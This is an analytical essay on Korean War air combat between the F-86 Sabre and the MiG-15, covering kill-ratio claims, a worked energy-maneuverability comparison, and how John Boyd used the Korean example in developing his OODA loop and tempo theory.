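# Korean War Air Combat and the Evidence for John Boyd's Theory of Tempo

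## What happened in MiG Alley, and who was John Boyd?

John Boyd (1927–1997) was a US Air Force fighter pilot who later became a theorist of war. His best-known idea is the OODA loop, a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action that every combatant repeats. Boyd argued that the side which completes the cycle faster confuses the other side and so defeats it. His most prominent early example came from the Korean War of 1950–1953, in which Americans flying the F-86 Sabre fought Soviet-built MiG-15s. The two jets seemed about equal, yet the US Air Force believed its Sabres had shot down roughly ten MiGs for every Sabre lost.

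Historians have since put that lopsided kill ratio much lower, and a Sabre pilot could win a fight for reasons that had little to do with how fast he decided. Many readers of Boyd have thought the original result showed that the faster decision-maker wins. Robinson argues in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop* that the Korean example was decisive in spreading the theory because its advocates had no more compelling evidence.

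### The air war

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950 with about 132 combat aircraft, propeller-driven types handed down by the Soviet Union. According to the Air Force History and Museums Program's *Mig Alley* (2000), the Americans had air superiority by 20 July, meaning they could fly missions without serious interference. By late October the United Nations forces, most of them American, had advanced almost to the Yalu River, the border between North Korea and the Chinese region of Manchuria.

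A Soviet air division with 122 MiG-15s had meanwhile set up its headquarters at Antung, on the Chinese bank of the river. An American reconnaissance crew spotted 75 fighters on the airfield there on 18 October, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, commanders were not much alarmed. On 1 November six MiGs attacked a flight of F-51 Mustangs, propeller fighters from the Second World War, on the Korean side, but the Mustangs escaped. Later that month a Chinese army of some 300,000 men attacked and drove the UN forces back into South Korea.

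The best American fighter in the theater, the straight-winged F-80 jet, was about 100 miles per hour slower than the MiG. The Air Force therefore rushed over a wing of F-86 Sabres that had been guarding American airspace, and they began flying combat missions in December. The Sabres soon lost their forward airfields to the Chinese advance and had to withdraw to Japan, too far away to reach the Yalu. They returned in March 1951, and the fighting stayed in much the same area for the next two years.

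The MiGs flew from Antung and other fields in Manchuria, which American orders put off limits to bombing. The Sabres flew from Kimpo and Suwon, near Seoul, about 200 miles to the south. Most of the fights between them took place in what American pilots called MiG Alley, the wedge of northwestern North Korea between the Yalu and the Chongchon River. A Sabre had fuel for about twenty minutes there, and less if it had to fight, while a MiG pilot could stay on the ground until the Sabres approached. The Soviets and Chinese also had more planes. In June 1951 they had more than 445 MiGs in the theater, against 44 Sabres in Korea and another 45 in Japan.

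The MiGs were in Manchuria to defend against American bombers rather than to fight Sabres. In a report written at the war's end, the Soviet Air Forces (1953) described their first task as protecting the Yalu bridges, the airfields around Antung and a hydroelectric station. They had some success. According to Air & Space Magazine's *The Jet that Shocked the West*, MiGs brought down six of nine B-29s on one day in October 1951, which the Americans named Black Tuesday, and from November the B-29s flew only at night.

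Soviet pilots, several of them veterans of the Second World War, flew these first missions, and Moscow tried to hide their involvement. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley* describes MiGs in Chinese or North Korean markings and pilots under orders to use only Korean phrases on the radio. During fights they forgot, and Sabre pilots heard Russian. The Americans called the best of their opponents "honchos", from the Japanese for "boss". Washington also kept quiet, for fear that public anger would push it into a wider war. Soviet veterans began to talk openly only in 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991), so for almost forty years nobody could properly check American victory figures against the other side's records.

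Chinese and North Korean pilots took over a growing share of the flying. No Kum-Sok, a North Korean pilot who defected with his MiG in 1953 and later took the name Kenneth Rowe, told HistoryNet that the Soviets had rushed him and his comrades through training because they wanted men who could speak Korean in the air.

Accounts conflict on when the Soviets left, which matters here because Boyd flew only in the last months before the armistice of 27 July 1953. Air & Space Forces Magazine says they had left Manchuria by early May 1953, after Stalin's death in March. But the Soviet Air Forces reported 18,152 daytime sorties (single flights by single aircraft) in the first seven months of 1953, or about 2,600 a month compared with 1,961 a month in 1952. They also reported that two fighter divisions were still in place at the end of August. The Soviet report is surely the better authority on where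 Soviet pilots were. By the last months of the war, however, some of those pilots were avoiding combat. The MiG ace Nikolay Ivanov, whom Robinson quotes, recalled that nobody wanted to be the last man killed.

### The two fighters

The Sabre and the MiG-15 were both single-seat, single-engine jets with wings swept back at 35 degrees, a shape that lets an aircraft fly closer to the speed of sound before drag builds up. American and Soviet designers had both drawn on captured German research. The two jets looked so alike that a few American pilots shot down Sabres by mistake.

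The MiG was smaller and lighter than the Sabre, with an engine that Soviet engineers had copied from a British Rolls-Royce design. It climbed better and flew higher. The Soviet Air Forces reported that fighters usually fought each other at 8,000 to 12,000 meters, and that the Americans tried to stay below 8,000 because the Sabre's performance fell off sharply above that height. Boyd thought the MiG had the better sustained turn, which is the tightest turn an aircraft can hold without losing speed or height. He thought its instantaneous turn, the hardest it could make for a moment, was better than the Sabre's at some speeds and altitudes and worse at others. The MiG became unstable near its top speed.

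Neither aircraft had ideal guns. The Sabre's six .50-caliber machine guns together fired 120 bullets a second, but the bullets were too light to bring down a MiG except at close range. The MiG carried one 37 mm cannon and two 23 mm cannons. Their shells did far more damage, but the cannons fired too slowly to hit a fast-moving Sabre often.

Two other features of the Sabre mattered most in Boyd's later argument. Its bubble canopy, a clear dome over the cockpit, gave the pilot a better view of the sky around him. Its hydraulic controls used pressurized fluid to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, so the pilot did not have to move them against the airflow with his own strength. Boyd compared them to power steering in a car.

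The name "Sabre" covered several variants. The later F-86E and F-86F had a new hydraulic control system with no manual backup, and they responded to the stick more quickly than the early F-86A. They also carried a new gunsight that used radar to measure the range to the target, and the F flew considerably better than its predecessors. The Soviets improved their fighter too, with the MiG-15bis. Robinson warns against describing "the Sabre" without naming the variant. The warning applies with some force to Boyd, because his explanation relies on the controls and he arrived when the later models were already in service.

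Pilots in these fights disagreed about which jet was better, and some preferred the enemy's. Charles Cleveland, a Sabre pilot with five victories, remembered the MiG as "a wonderful airplane". No Kum-Sok, who had flown nearly 100 missions in the MiG, had no doubt that the Sabre was the better fighter, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *MiG Alley*.

### Claims and exchange ratios

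An exchange ratio is the number of enemy aircraft one side destroys in air combat divided by the number of its own aircraft it loses in that combat. By the end of December 1950, for example, the Americans had counted eight MiGs shot down for one Sabre lost, an exchange ratio of 8:1 if all eight MiGs were really shot down.

A pilot in a jet fight sees smoke, or a MiG falling into cloud, but cannot follow it to the ground. His air force then records a claim, a victory that his own side credits to him whether or not the enemy's records show a loss. The Soviet corps in Manchuria claimed 315 Sabres in 1952 alone, but the US Air Force lost 224 in the entire war, including accidents, according to the official figure that Robinson cites. Even if the American figure is somewhat low, many of the Sabres claimed in 1952 must have survived.

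Claims also explain how both sides could believe they had won. The Soviet Air Forces divided their 1,097 claims against all types of aircraft by 319 MiGs lost and got a ratio of 3.4:1 in their favor. The Americans made a similar calculation from their own claims and got 10:1 in theirs. A ratio based on one side's claims is weak evidence for any theory of why that side won.

### John Boyd

Boyd grew up in Erie, Pennsylvania, during the Depression, the fourth of five children. His father died when he was three. *A New Conception of War* (Brown, 2018) reconstructs his career from his service records and a long interview he gave Air Force historians in 1977. Boyd enlisted near the end of the Second World War and applied for flight training, but the Army rejected him for low aptitude. He became a gun-turret mechanic instead and served in occupied Japan. Later, at the University of Iowa, he joined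 the officer training program for the extra money. The Air Force commissioned him in July 1951 and, after flight school, assigned him to fly the Sabre.

Boyd reached Korea on 27 March 1953, four months before the armistice. His records show 29 missions and 44 hours in combat. AVweb's *Review of “Boyd”*, on Robert Coram's popular biography, gives the same number of missions and adds that he damaged one MiG. A typical tour was 100 missions. Boyd never flew enough missions to lead, so he flew as a wingman, guarding the leader, who did the shooting. He finished the war without a credited victory. In the interview, he said he crossed the Yalu against orders with a British exchange officer. They found a swarm of MiGs, the British pilot's aircraft lost all electrical power and could not fire, and the two men spent the whole fight trying to stay alive.

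If all his missions reached MiG Alley, and the twenty-minute limit still held in 1953, Boyd spent less than ten hours there. He also flew during an unusual part of the war, when the Air Force had just sent many more Sabres to Korea and the opposition had grown cautious. Dick Becker, who flew Sabres in 1951, remembered the first year as a draw. Robinson thinks Boyd would have distrusted the 10:1 figure if he had flown a full tour alongside men like Becker. Nobody can know that, but Boyd's months in Korea gave him little reason to question the figure.

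His reputation came afterwards. In 1954 the Air Force posted him to Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where he taught at the Fighter Weapons School, its advanced course for fighter pilots. He thought the school was little more than a gunnery school, because students practiced on a banner towed in a straight line, so he taught them how to get into a position to shoot. He had a standing $40 bet that he could get behind any pilot within 40 seconds of the start of a mock fight, and supposedly he never lost. The story comes from Coram, whose book Brown faults elsewhere for inaccuracies. Before leaving Nellis, Boyd wrote the *Aerial Attack Study*, a manual that explained the reasoning behind each maneuver and its counter instead of just listing them.

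While studying engineering at Georgia Tech, Boyd tutored some fellow students in thermodynamics. He tried to explain air combat to them and found himself describing it as a trade between height and speed. From this he developed energy-maneuverability theory, a method of comparing aircraft by how fast each can gain or lose energy at a given speed, altitude and turn. He worked it out at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida from 1962, partly on government computers he had no permission to use, and concluded that Soviet fighters outperformed American ones in most conditions. His briefings on this displeased the generals, but the Air Force still moved him to the Pentagon in 1966. There he helped shape the F-15 and then quietly promoted the two experimental light fighters that led to the F-16. He spent 1972 and 1973 in Thailand, commanding an air base for part of that time, and retired as a colonel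 in 1975.

He turned from aircraft to war in general only after this. He preferred talking to writing, so he wrote little for publication and set out his ideas in briefings that he revised for years, above all "Patterns of Conflict". His argument about Korea therefore survives mainly in slides, recordings and interviews. The Marine Corps based its 1989 doctrine manual, *Warfighting*, largely on his ideas.

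### The OODA loop

Suppose a Sabre pilot is chasing a MiG and observes it roll to the left. From training and past fights, he judges that the MiG is starting a turn too tight for him to follow at this height. This judgment is orientation, the stage that Boyd's early versions of the loop left out. He decides to pull up and come down on the MiG from above, then acts by moving the stick. The MiG pilot is going through the same stages in response to the Sabre. If he is slower, the Sabre will have moved by the time he responds to its last position, and his next response will come even later. The historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower pilot to a chess player who gets one move for every two his opponent makes.

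Boyd believed that this disadvantage grows until the slower man is disoriented and close to panic, and he thought this explained what had happened to the MiG pilots in Korea.

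## What does energy-maneuverability theory say about the Sabre and the MiG?

The MiG-15 was mostly the better fighter by the measures of energy-maneuverability theory. It had about as much thrust as the best wartime Sabre and weighed much less, so it could gain energy faster. Boyd accepted this, which is why the Sabre's reported success puzzled him.

### From energy height to specific excess power

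A pilot can dive to turn height into speed, or pull up to turn speed back into height. Engineers traditionally calculated climbs as though speed stayed constant and only height changed. Cliff (1998) notes in *Energy-State Models* that this is inconsistent, because the best climbing speed it gives changes with altitude, so an aircraft that follows it is accelerating. Counting both height and speed as energy removes this inconsistency.

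Take an aircraft of mass m at altitude h, flying at true airspeed V (its speed through the air around it). It has potential energy mgh and kinetic energy ½mV², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second per second. Divide the total by the aircraft's weight, W = mg, and the result is its energy height, hₑ:

hₑ = h + V²/2g

Energy height is the altitude an aircraft would reach if it could trade all its speed for height without loss. For example, an aircraft at 30,000 feet and Mach 0.8 is flying at about 796 feet per second. V²/2g is then roughly 9,800 feet, so the aircraft's energy height is about 39,800 feet.

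In a fight, the rate at which energy height changes matters more than its value at any one moment. That rate has two parts, one for climbing and one for accelerating:

dhₑ/dt = dh/dt + (V/g)(dV/dt)

The forces on the aircraft determine this rate. Thrust, T, pushes it forward and drag, D, holds it back. If it is climbing at an angle γ above the horizontal, part of its weight, W sin γ, also holds it back. By Newton's second law:

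T − D − W sin γ = (W/g)(dV/dt)

Now multiply both sides by V/W. Since V sin γ is the rate of climb, dh/dt, the equation becomes:

V(T − D)/W = dh/dt + (V/g)(dV/dt)

The right-hand side is the rate of change of energy height from before. The left-hand side is specific excess power, Pₛ:

Pₛ = V(T − D)/W

The derivation assumes that the thrust points along the flight path and that the weight barely changes from one moment to the next. Pₛ is measured in feet per second. A pilot whose aircraft has a Pₛ of 50 can climb at 50 feet per second without slowing down, or stay level and use all of it to accelerate. If drag exceeds thrust, Pₛ is negative and he must lose speed, height or both.

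### How to read a turn-rate diagram

Turning costs energy because the wing has to produce more lift, and more lift brings more drag. Pilots measure how hard they are turning by the load factor, n, which is lift divided by weight. A pilot "pulling 3 g" has a load factor of 3. In a level turn, some of the lift holds the aircraft up and the rest pulls it around, at a turn rate ω in radians per second:

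ω = g√(n² − 1)/V

At the same load factor, a faster aircraft turns more slowly. Boyd taught a closely related formula at the Fighter Weapons School. *Aerial Attack Study* (Boyd, 1964) gives the example of a fighter at Mach 1 that pulls 2 g as it fires a Sidewinder missile. The missile reaches Mach 2.7, so it has to pull 5.4 g just to match the fighter's rate of turn.

A turn-rate diagram plots turn rate against speed for one aircraft at one altitude. Two limits form its upper edge. At lower speeds, the turn is limited by lift, and the wing stalls if the pilot pulls any harder. This limit rises with speed because faster air gives the wing more lift. At higher speeds, the limit is the greatest load factor the airframe can safely bear. It slopes downward because the same load factor produces a slower turn at a higher speed. The aircraft makes its best instantaneous turn at the speed where the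 two limits meet.

The line where Pₛ is zero runs below that edge. On this line thrust equals drag, so the pilot can keep turning without losing speed or height. MiGFlug's *Energy-Maneuverability* calls it the most important line on the chart. Above the line he turns faster but loses energy, and below it he has energy to spare. To compare two fighters, an analyst lays one diagram over the other and looks for the speeds at which each has the higher line.

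Boyd's own charts were slightly different. According to its abstract, *Energy-Maneuverability Theory* (Boyd, 1965) plots load factor against speed to show instantaneous maneuverability, and altitude against Mach number to show sustained maneuverability. The abstract calls the altitude and Mach number charts "the most valuable diagrams". A designer could use them to see at which altitudes and speeds a fighter would have the advantage, as well as how tightly it turned at one height.

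### The F-86F against the MiG-15bis

This comparison puts the F-86F, the best Sabre of the war, and the MiG-15bis in level flight at 30,000 feet (about 9,100 meters) and Mach 0.8. The altitude is within the band where the Soviet Air Forces reported most fights between fighters.

The weights and wing areas below are rounded from commonly published figures for aircraft without drop tanks. The two engines had almost the same rated thrust at sea level, about 5,900 pounds. Jet engines lose thrust in thin air, so the comparison assumes that each gives 2,300 pounds at this height and speed.

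Drag is the least certain input. The calculation uses a standard approximation:

D = qS(0.014 + 0.085C²)

S is the wing area, and q is the dynamic pressure, which is half the air density times the speed squared, or about 282 pounds per square foot in these conditions. C is the lift coefficient, nW/qS, which measures the lift per square foot of wing relative to the dynamic pressure. The 0.014 is the drag the aircraft would have with no lift, and 0.085 sets the extra drag that comes with lift. Both aircraft get the same two numbers because they had similar shapes and the same wing sweep. Both also get the same maximum lift coefficient, 0.8. These are estimates, not flight-test results, and they ignore the extra drag and shaking that set in close to the speed of sound.

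For the Sabre in straight and level flight, C is 14,000/(282 × 302), or 0.164, which gives a drag of about 1,390 pounds. That leaves 910 pounds of excess thrust, so Pₛ is 796 × 910/14,000, or about 52 feet per second. Setting drag equal to thrust and solving for n gives the sustained turn.

| At 30,000 feet and Mach 0.8 | F-86F | MiG-15bis |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (pounds) | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| Wing area (square feet) | 302 | 222 |
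| Assumed thrust (pounds) | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Drag in level flight (pounds) | 1,390 | 1,040 |
| Pₛ in level flight (feet per second) | 52 | 91 |
| Sustained load factor | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Sustained turn (degrees per second) | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Instantaneous turn (degrees per second) | 11.0 | 10.3 |
| Pₛ in the instantaneous turn (feet per second) | −200 | −143 |

The theory gives the MiG a large advantage in level flight. The MiG could climb at about 5,500 feet per minute without slowing down, against 3,100 for the Sabre. Accelerating in level flight, the MiG would gain about 2.5 miles per hour every second and the Sabre about 1.4. The MiG would complete a sustained circle in 56 seconds and the Sabre in 72.

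The Sabre has a slight edge in the instantaneous turn because it carries slightly less weight per square foot of wing. But its pilot would lose 200 feet of energy height per second in such a turn. After ten seconds he would have lost about 2,000 feet of altitude if he held his speed, and he would then face a MiG that could regain energy faster than he could.

Different drag figures would change these numbers, but probably not the order of the two aircraft in level flight. The MiG would lose its lead in Pₛ only if it had about 50% more drag or its engine produced about a quarter less thrust than the Sabre's. The two aircraft are much closer in instantaneous turn, and a modest difference in maximum lift could reverse their order. The earlier F-86A and F-86E had weaker engines than the F-86F, so they would do worse against the MiG in climb and acceleration.

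Boyd described the two aircraft in much the same way. Robinson quotes him as saying that the MiG "could out-climb, out-accelerate the F-86, throughout the entire envelope", meaning at every combination of speed and altitude at which the aircraft could fly. He also rated the MiG better in sustained turns, though not always in instantaneous ones. The calculation supports him at one point in that envelope, which is not enough to establish his claim for all of it. It also leaves out the MiG's instability near its top speed.

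On this evidence, a Sabre pilot should not have won easily. If he entered a long turning fight at equal speed and height, the MiG would slowly gain on him, and a MiG pilot who disliked his position could usually climb away. Yet the reported kill ratio was 10:1 in the Sabre's favor. The Far East Air Forces, the American air command in the theater, attributed this to tactics, better pilots and better armament. Boyd agreed that American pilots were generally better trained but did not think this was enough to explain so large a margin.

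However, the puzzle depends on the 10:1 ratio, which Boyd's calculations could show to be surprising but could not confirm. If the Sabres had won by only a small margin, good pilots and tactics could plausibly have made up for the MiG's advantage in energy.

### Did Korea inspire the theory?

Several writers have traced energy-maneuverability theory to Korea, which is understandable because Boyd flew Sabres there and later compared American fighters with Soviet ones. Military.com's *Lessons from the Korean War* (2025) makes the connection most directly. It describes how Sabre pilots learned to stay above the MiGs, attack in fast passes and climb away before the enemy could react, and claims that these tactics became the foundation of Boyd's theory.

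Such attacks trade height for speed, and Boyd's equations describe that trade. But fighter pilots had dived on their enemies from above since the First World War, and they could do so without a way to measure the trade. Showing that MiG Alley was the foundation of the theory would require some record of Boyd working from those tactics to his equations, and his own account of how he reached them is different.

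The account of how Boyd discovered energy-maneuverability theory relies heavily on interviews with him. Brown's *John Boyd* quotes a May 1973 interview in which Boyd recalled tutoring fellow students at Georgia Tech. He told them to square the airspeed to get kinetic energy, then realized what he had done. "I had never seen anybody treat it from an energy viewpoint," he said, adding that he had "just said it by accident".

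Boyd does not mention Korea in the passage that Brown quotes. The interview is more valuable because it dates from 1973, before he began giving the briefings in which the Sabre and the MiG became his main example. But he was recalling events more than ten years old, and he may have made his discovery sound more sudden than it was because that makes a better story. Later books do not always provide an independent check on his account. Slightly East of New's *The Autobiography of John Boyd* (2024) notes that Robert Coram's biography used a lot of material from Boyd's 1977 interview.

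Boyd's writing before Georgia Tech also suggests that he moved gradually from tactics to energy. He did much of the work on the *Aerial Attack Study* in his off-duty hours in late 1959 and early 1960, and the Air Force classified it as secret until 1964. Its examples include the F-100 Super Sabre, a supersonic successor to the F-86, and its first part explains how to attack a bomber with a cannon or a Sidewinder missile. These weapons and speeds were typical of the late 1950s rather than the Korean War.

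The study already contains some of the mathematics of maneuver, including how quickly a fighter must turn to keep its nose on a target, given the target's speed, its distance and the angle between the two flight paths. At this stage, Boyd analyzed maneuver geometrically, using the position of one aircraft relative to another. Air University, the Air Force's center for military education, describes the later theory as expanding the study's insights with ideas from thermodynamics. That description fits Boyd's own account, and it implies that his six years of teaching at Nellis contributed more to the theory than his four months in Korea.

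Boyd and Tom Christie, a civilian mathematician, finished the theory at Eglin Air Force Base in the early 1960s. According to Grant Hammond's introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd used dummy accounts to obtain several hundred thousand dollars' worth of computer time, and the two men plotted every American fighter against every Soviet fighter at different speeds, altitudes and load factors. The Air Force nearly court-martialed Boyd for theft, then gave him two awards.

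Hammond's claim that every Soviet fighter turned out to be more maneuverable than its American counterpart is too sweeping for the Sabre and the MiG, because it leaves out the instantaneous turn.

It is unclear how much of the mathematics was new. In 1954, Edward Rutowski, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, had published an energy method for calculating aircraft performance. Acquisition Talk's *John Boyd and the development of EM theory* (2019) reports doubts about whether Boyd reached his equations independently of Rutowski, and says that Boyd admitted using Rutowski's methods to draw the charts. If Boyd did rely on Rutowski's work, an important part of the theory came from engineers who were trying to calculate efficient climbs. Boyd and Christie's main contribution was to use energy to compare opposing fighters across the whole range of conditions in which they might meet.

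The best evidence that energy-maneuverability theory originated in Korea comes from people who knew Boyd late in life. Senator Charles Grassley, who had worked with Boyd on defense reform, gave a tribute after his death in 1997. In that tribute, *Col. John Boyd* (Grassley, 1997), he said that Boyd started by asking why the Sabre had dominated a superior aircraft, and that the search for an answer led him first to the *Aerial Attack Study* and then to energy-maneuverability theory. But Grassley met Boyd only in 1983, after Boyd had spent several years using Korea in his briefings. The *New York Times* obituary that Grassley had reprinted with his speech instead connects the Korean puzzle to the OODA loop, and the energy theory to a conversation at Georgia Tech over hamburgers and beer.

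The obituary's division makes more sense. A theory that favors the MiG cannot explain why the Sabre won, so if Boyd had developed it for that purpose, he would have made the Sabre's success harder to explain. Korea probably gave him a lasting interest in air combat and in how Soviet and American fighters compared, but there is little evidence that the theory's content came from MiG Alley.

### What the theory leaves out

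Each value of Pₛ applies to an aircraft already flying at a given speed, altitude and load factor. The formula does not include the time the pilot needs to reach that condition from another one.

Suppose a Sabre pilot in a sustained left turn wants to turn right instead. The two turns can have the same speed, altitude, load factor and Pₛ, in which case they occupy the same point on the diagram. To change from one to the other, he has to roll the aircraft through about 130 degrees, and the diagram does not show how long that takes.

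A small difference in this time could matter as much as the MiG's better sustained turn. In the worked example, the MiG gains about 1.4 degrees on the Sabre every second. If both pilots reversed direction and the MiG took a second and a half longer, the Sabre would turn about 7.5 degrees during the delay. The MiG would need more than five seconds of steady turning to make that up, and if the Sabre reversed again before then, the gap would widen. The delay is hypothetical, but the example shows how a fighter that looks worse on an energy chart could still gain position in a fight with many changes of direction.

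Boyd later called such quick changes "fast transients". Robinson reports that by 1989 Boyd was telling audiences that "in a sense" the Sabre had been the better airplane, if they compared the two using the OODA loop.

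## How did Boyd get from the Sabre and the MiG to a theory of tempo?

In an August 1976 briefing, about a year after he retired, Boyd moved from air combat to war in general between one chart and the next. The Sabre's success in Korea was one of three puzzles behind the briefing, and within two years it had become the main example he gave his audiences. When a critic later questioned the figures, Boyd replied that the OODA loop had come from somewhere else.

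### From fast transients to tempo

Shortly after leaving the Air Force, Boyd took a small contract with NASA, the American space and aeronautics agency. As Richards (2013), in *John Boyd, Conceptual Spiral, and the meaning of life*, explains, Boyd was to account for differences between manned simulations of air combat and mock fights in real aircraft. The contract led to a briefing, Boyd's *New Conception for Air-to-Air Combat* (1976), and the signed original carries the date 4 August. (Hammond's introduction to the *Discourse* lists Boyd's work on fast transients among the essays he wrote on active duty, which cannot be right if it means this briefing.)

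Boyd introduced the term "fast transient" in the briefing. According to Richards, who knew him well, he coined it to explain the NASA mismatch and two other results that seemed odd to him: the Sabre's dominance over the MiG-15 and the outcome of a 1974 contest between two prototype fighters, the YF-16 and the YF-17.

Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* quotes Boyd's definition, from chart 18, as the ability to "both lose energy and gain energy more quickly while outturning an adversary". Until about the late 1960s, fighter designers had concentrated on gaining energy. But a pilot with an enemy close behind him may want to slow down. If he turns hard and loses speed faster than his pursuer can, the pursuer overshoots and ends up in front of the defender's guns. The defender then needs to regain speed, either to follow or to get away.

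The Sabre meets only part of this definition. In the earlier estimates for 30,000 feet and Mach 0.8, the F-86F in its hardest turn turns slightly faster than the MiG-15bis but also loses energy faster. That loss is a disadvantage on an energy chart, though it can be an advantage by the standard of chart 18. The MiG is clearly better in the other half of the comparison because it regains energy much faster in level flight. To use Korea as an example, Boyd needed "fast transient" to mean, more loosely, any quick change from one maneuver to another, which depends at least as much on the controls as on energy.

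On the next chart, Boyd moved beyond aircraft. He took fast transients to suggest that one side wins by working at "a faster tempo" than the other, or inside the other's time scales. The slower side then finds its enemy's actions ambiguous and falls into "confusion and disorder". He ended the briefing with a rule for both air combat and waging war: "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." Richards adds that Boyd "somehow" supported the extension to war with references to mathematical logic and quantum mechanics, and wonders what the pilots and engineers thought of it.

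These two charts make very different claims. A test pilot could check the claim on chart 18 with instruments, because energy and turn rate have units. It is much harder to say what a rate of change is for an army or a government, and Slightly East of New calls this the most important question the briefing leaves open. Speed also brings victory in a different way. A pilot who overshoots is in trouble because of where his aircraft is, even if he understands what has happened. Boyd's tempo theory also requires the slower side to stop understanding the fight. Evidence that agile aircraft win dogfights supports the physical claim but not the psychological one.

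### Korea in the briefings

Boyd developed the claim about war in "Patterns of Conflict". His slides of January 1977 list "F-86 vs MiG-15" beside the German blitzkrieg of 1940 and an Israeli raid of 1976, presumably the rescue of hostages from Entebbe airport in Uganda that July. These events are very different: a six-week campaign, a one-night raid, and an air war of more than two years. Of the three, Boyd had taken part only in the Korean air war, which was also the only one with a kill ratio.

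The slides give little idea of how Boyd connected them. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who wrote the foreword to Brown's book, says the slides lacked detailed transitions because Boyd explained them aloud.

In the interview with Air Force historians on 28 January 1977, Boyd put the Sabre's exchange ratio at "somewhere between 10 and 14 to one rounded off to 11 to 1", which shows that he believed its success was at least as great as the official figure. Robinson found nearly the same words in a "Patterns of Conflict" briefing that Boyd gave on 26 May 1978, at a seminar on attacking tanks from the air at the Battelle laboratories in Columbus, Ohio. Boyd described the "observation-decision-action loop" there, and his most prominent example was the air war in Korea. The Sabre's bubble canopy improved observation, and its hydraulic controls let the pilot turn decisions into actions more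 quickly.

That version omits orientation. Chuck Spinney, another close associate, instead recalls in Slightly East of New's *How Boyd finally got to the OODA loop* (2020) that Boyd began with orient, decide and act, and added observation in 1975. The 1977 slides and the 1978 briefing both include observation but not orientation, so either Spinney's memory is wrong or Boyd dropped a stage and later restored it. The documents are more reliable evidence of what audiences heard.

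A better canopy and better controls could plausibly speed up a loop made of seeing, deciding and acting. In 1977 and 1978, Boyd could still treat pilot skill and the speed of the loop as separate explanations of the same ratio. Once he added orientation, which depends on experience and training, the two explanations overlapped, because a skilled pilot was by definition a pilot with a better loop.

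By the 1980s Boyd had stopped quoting a ratio, at least in the briefings that Robinson cites. In one from the early or mid-1980s, he told his audience that people had thought the MiG was the more maneuverable aircraft and that he would "dispel that myth". His reason was that "we have the OODA loop", which gave him a new way to compare the two aircraft.

This reverses the earlier argument. In 1978 the Sabre's victories were the evidence and the loop was the explanation. A few years later Boyd used the loop to establish that the Sabre had been the more maneuverable aircraft. That is reasonable once the loop has independent support. But if Korea was among the main reasons to believe in the loop, using the loop to show that the Sabre was more maneuverable is circular.

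Robinson suggests that Boyd may have stopped giving the ratio because he knew it was inaccurate. That is possible, but a few recordings are weak evidence for it. Hammond, in the introduction to Boyd's *Discourse*, says he saw 19 versions of the briefing and that it changed constantly. Boyd may have left the ratio out only on some days, or thought that everybody knew it by then.

### The argument as a set of premises

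Boyd never published the Korean argument as a formal proof. Put together from the interview and the briefings, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Sabres destroyed about ten MiGs for every Sabre lost.
2. The MiG was equal or better on energy, so the aircraft's performance, as engineers then measured it, cannot explain the ratio.
3. American pilots were better trained, but not by enough to explain it either.
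4. The Sabre gave its pilot a better view and quicker controls.
5. The better view let him observe sooner, and the quicker controls let him act sooner on what he decided, so he completed his cycle faster than the MiG pilot.
6. The faster cycle confused the MiG pilots, and this accounts for the rest of the ratio.

Boyd argued by elimination. He listed the explanations he could think of, ruled out the familiar ones, and attributed what remained unexplained to the loop. Coram describes him listing each aircraft's attributes and going into "frequent trances" for days as he looked for the answer. Such an argument works only if the list of explanations is complete. The list above omits how many aircraft each side sent up, what their orders were, and where the fighting took place.

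The third premise is also hard to test without a number. Suppose, for illustration, that the exchange ratio is the product of three factors: the aircraft's energy performance, the pilots' skill, and the speed of the loop. Set the energy factor at 1, which is generous to the Sabre, and suppose that better American pilots alone would have produced a ratio of 3:1. If the true ratio was 10:1, the speed of the loop would account for a factor of about 3.3. If it was 4:1, the loop would account for a factor of only 1.3, and at 3:1 or below it would not be needed to explain the result. Historians now put the ratio well below 10:1, and some put it close to even.

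So the argument is very sensitive to its first premise, the kill ratio. If the ratio falls by half, so does the part Boyd attributed to the loop, and a modest error in the estimate of pilot skill could then eliminate it. Boyd would not have noticed this at 11:1, because almost any reasonable allowance for skill still leaves a large gap at that ratio.

The fourth premise is the most secure. Robinson notes that Sabre pilots already knew that the canopy and the controls gave them advantages. Boyd added the claim that these advantages worked by shortening a cycle. But the argument as Robinson sets it out includes no measurements of either pilot's cycle, and the size of the difference matters. Van Creveld's losing chess player gets one move for every two that his opponent makes, which in a dogfight would mean a cycle twice as long. If the Sabre pilot needed four seconds per cycle and the MiG pilot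 five, the Sabre pilot would gain one extra cycle every 20 seconds. If the MiG pilot needed only 4.2 seconds, gaining one cycle would take 84 seconds of continuous maneuvering, and most pilots would have run, fired or lost sight of each other by then.

A defender of Boyd could reply that counting cycles misses his point. A small delay at the right moment might make a MiG pilot misunderstand the whole fight, and his confusion could then grow by itself. That may be true of some fights, but it is a claim about what MiG pilots were thinking, and the best evidence for it would be their testimony. The exchange ratio cannot provide that evidence, because it counts a loss the same way whether or not the pilot was confused.

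Richards defends Boyd more generally, writing that he built something new from pieces he had collected in many fields rather than marshaling "anecdotes, data, quotes, and arguments" to establish a thesis. On this view, the Korean air war was only one of those pieces, and the theory has to be judged by how useful it is. This is a fair description of how Boyd worked, but accepting it means giving up the idea, held by many of his readers, that Korea showed the theory to be true.

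### Spiller's challenge and the two prototypes

In the early 1980s Roger Spiller, of the US Army's staff college, wrote an unpublished critique of Boyd and sent him a copy. Spiller wrote that the OODA loop was based on the fights between the Sabre and the MiG. He said nobody had openly challenged the "basic data" behind it, but classified information apparently existed that might call the conclusions into question. Boyd had told him in conversation that he knew of this information and did not think it would affect his view.

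Boyd wrote two comments in response, which Robinson takes from Brown's book. He disputed the claim about the foundation of the loop, writing that it "came from work and anomalies associated with evolution and flight tests" of the YF-16 and YF-17. He answered the remark about classified information by noting that he had been referring to the University of Chicago's work on the Korean War.

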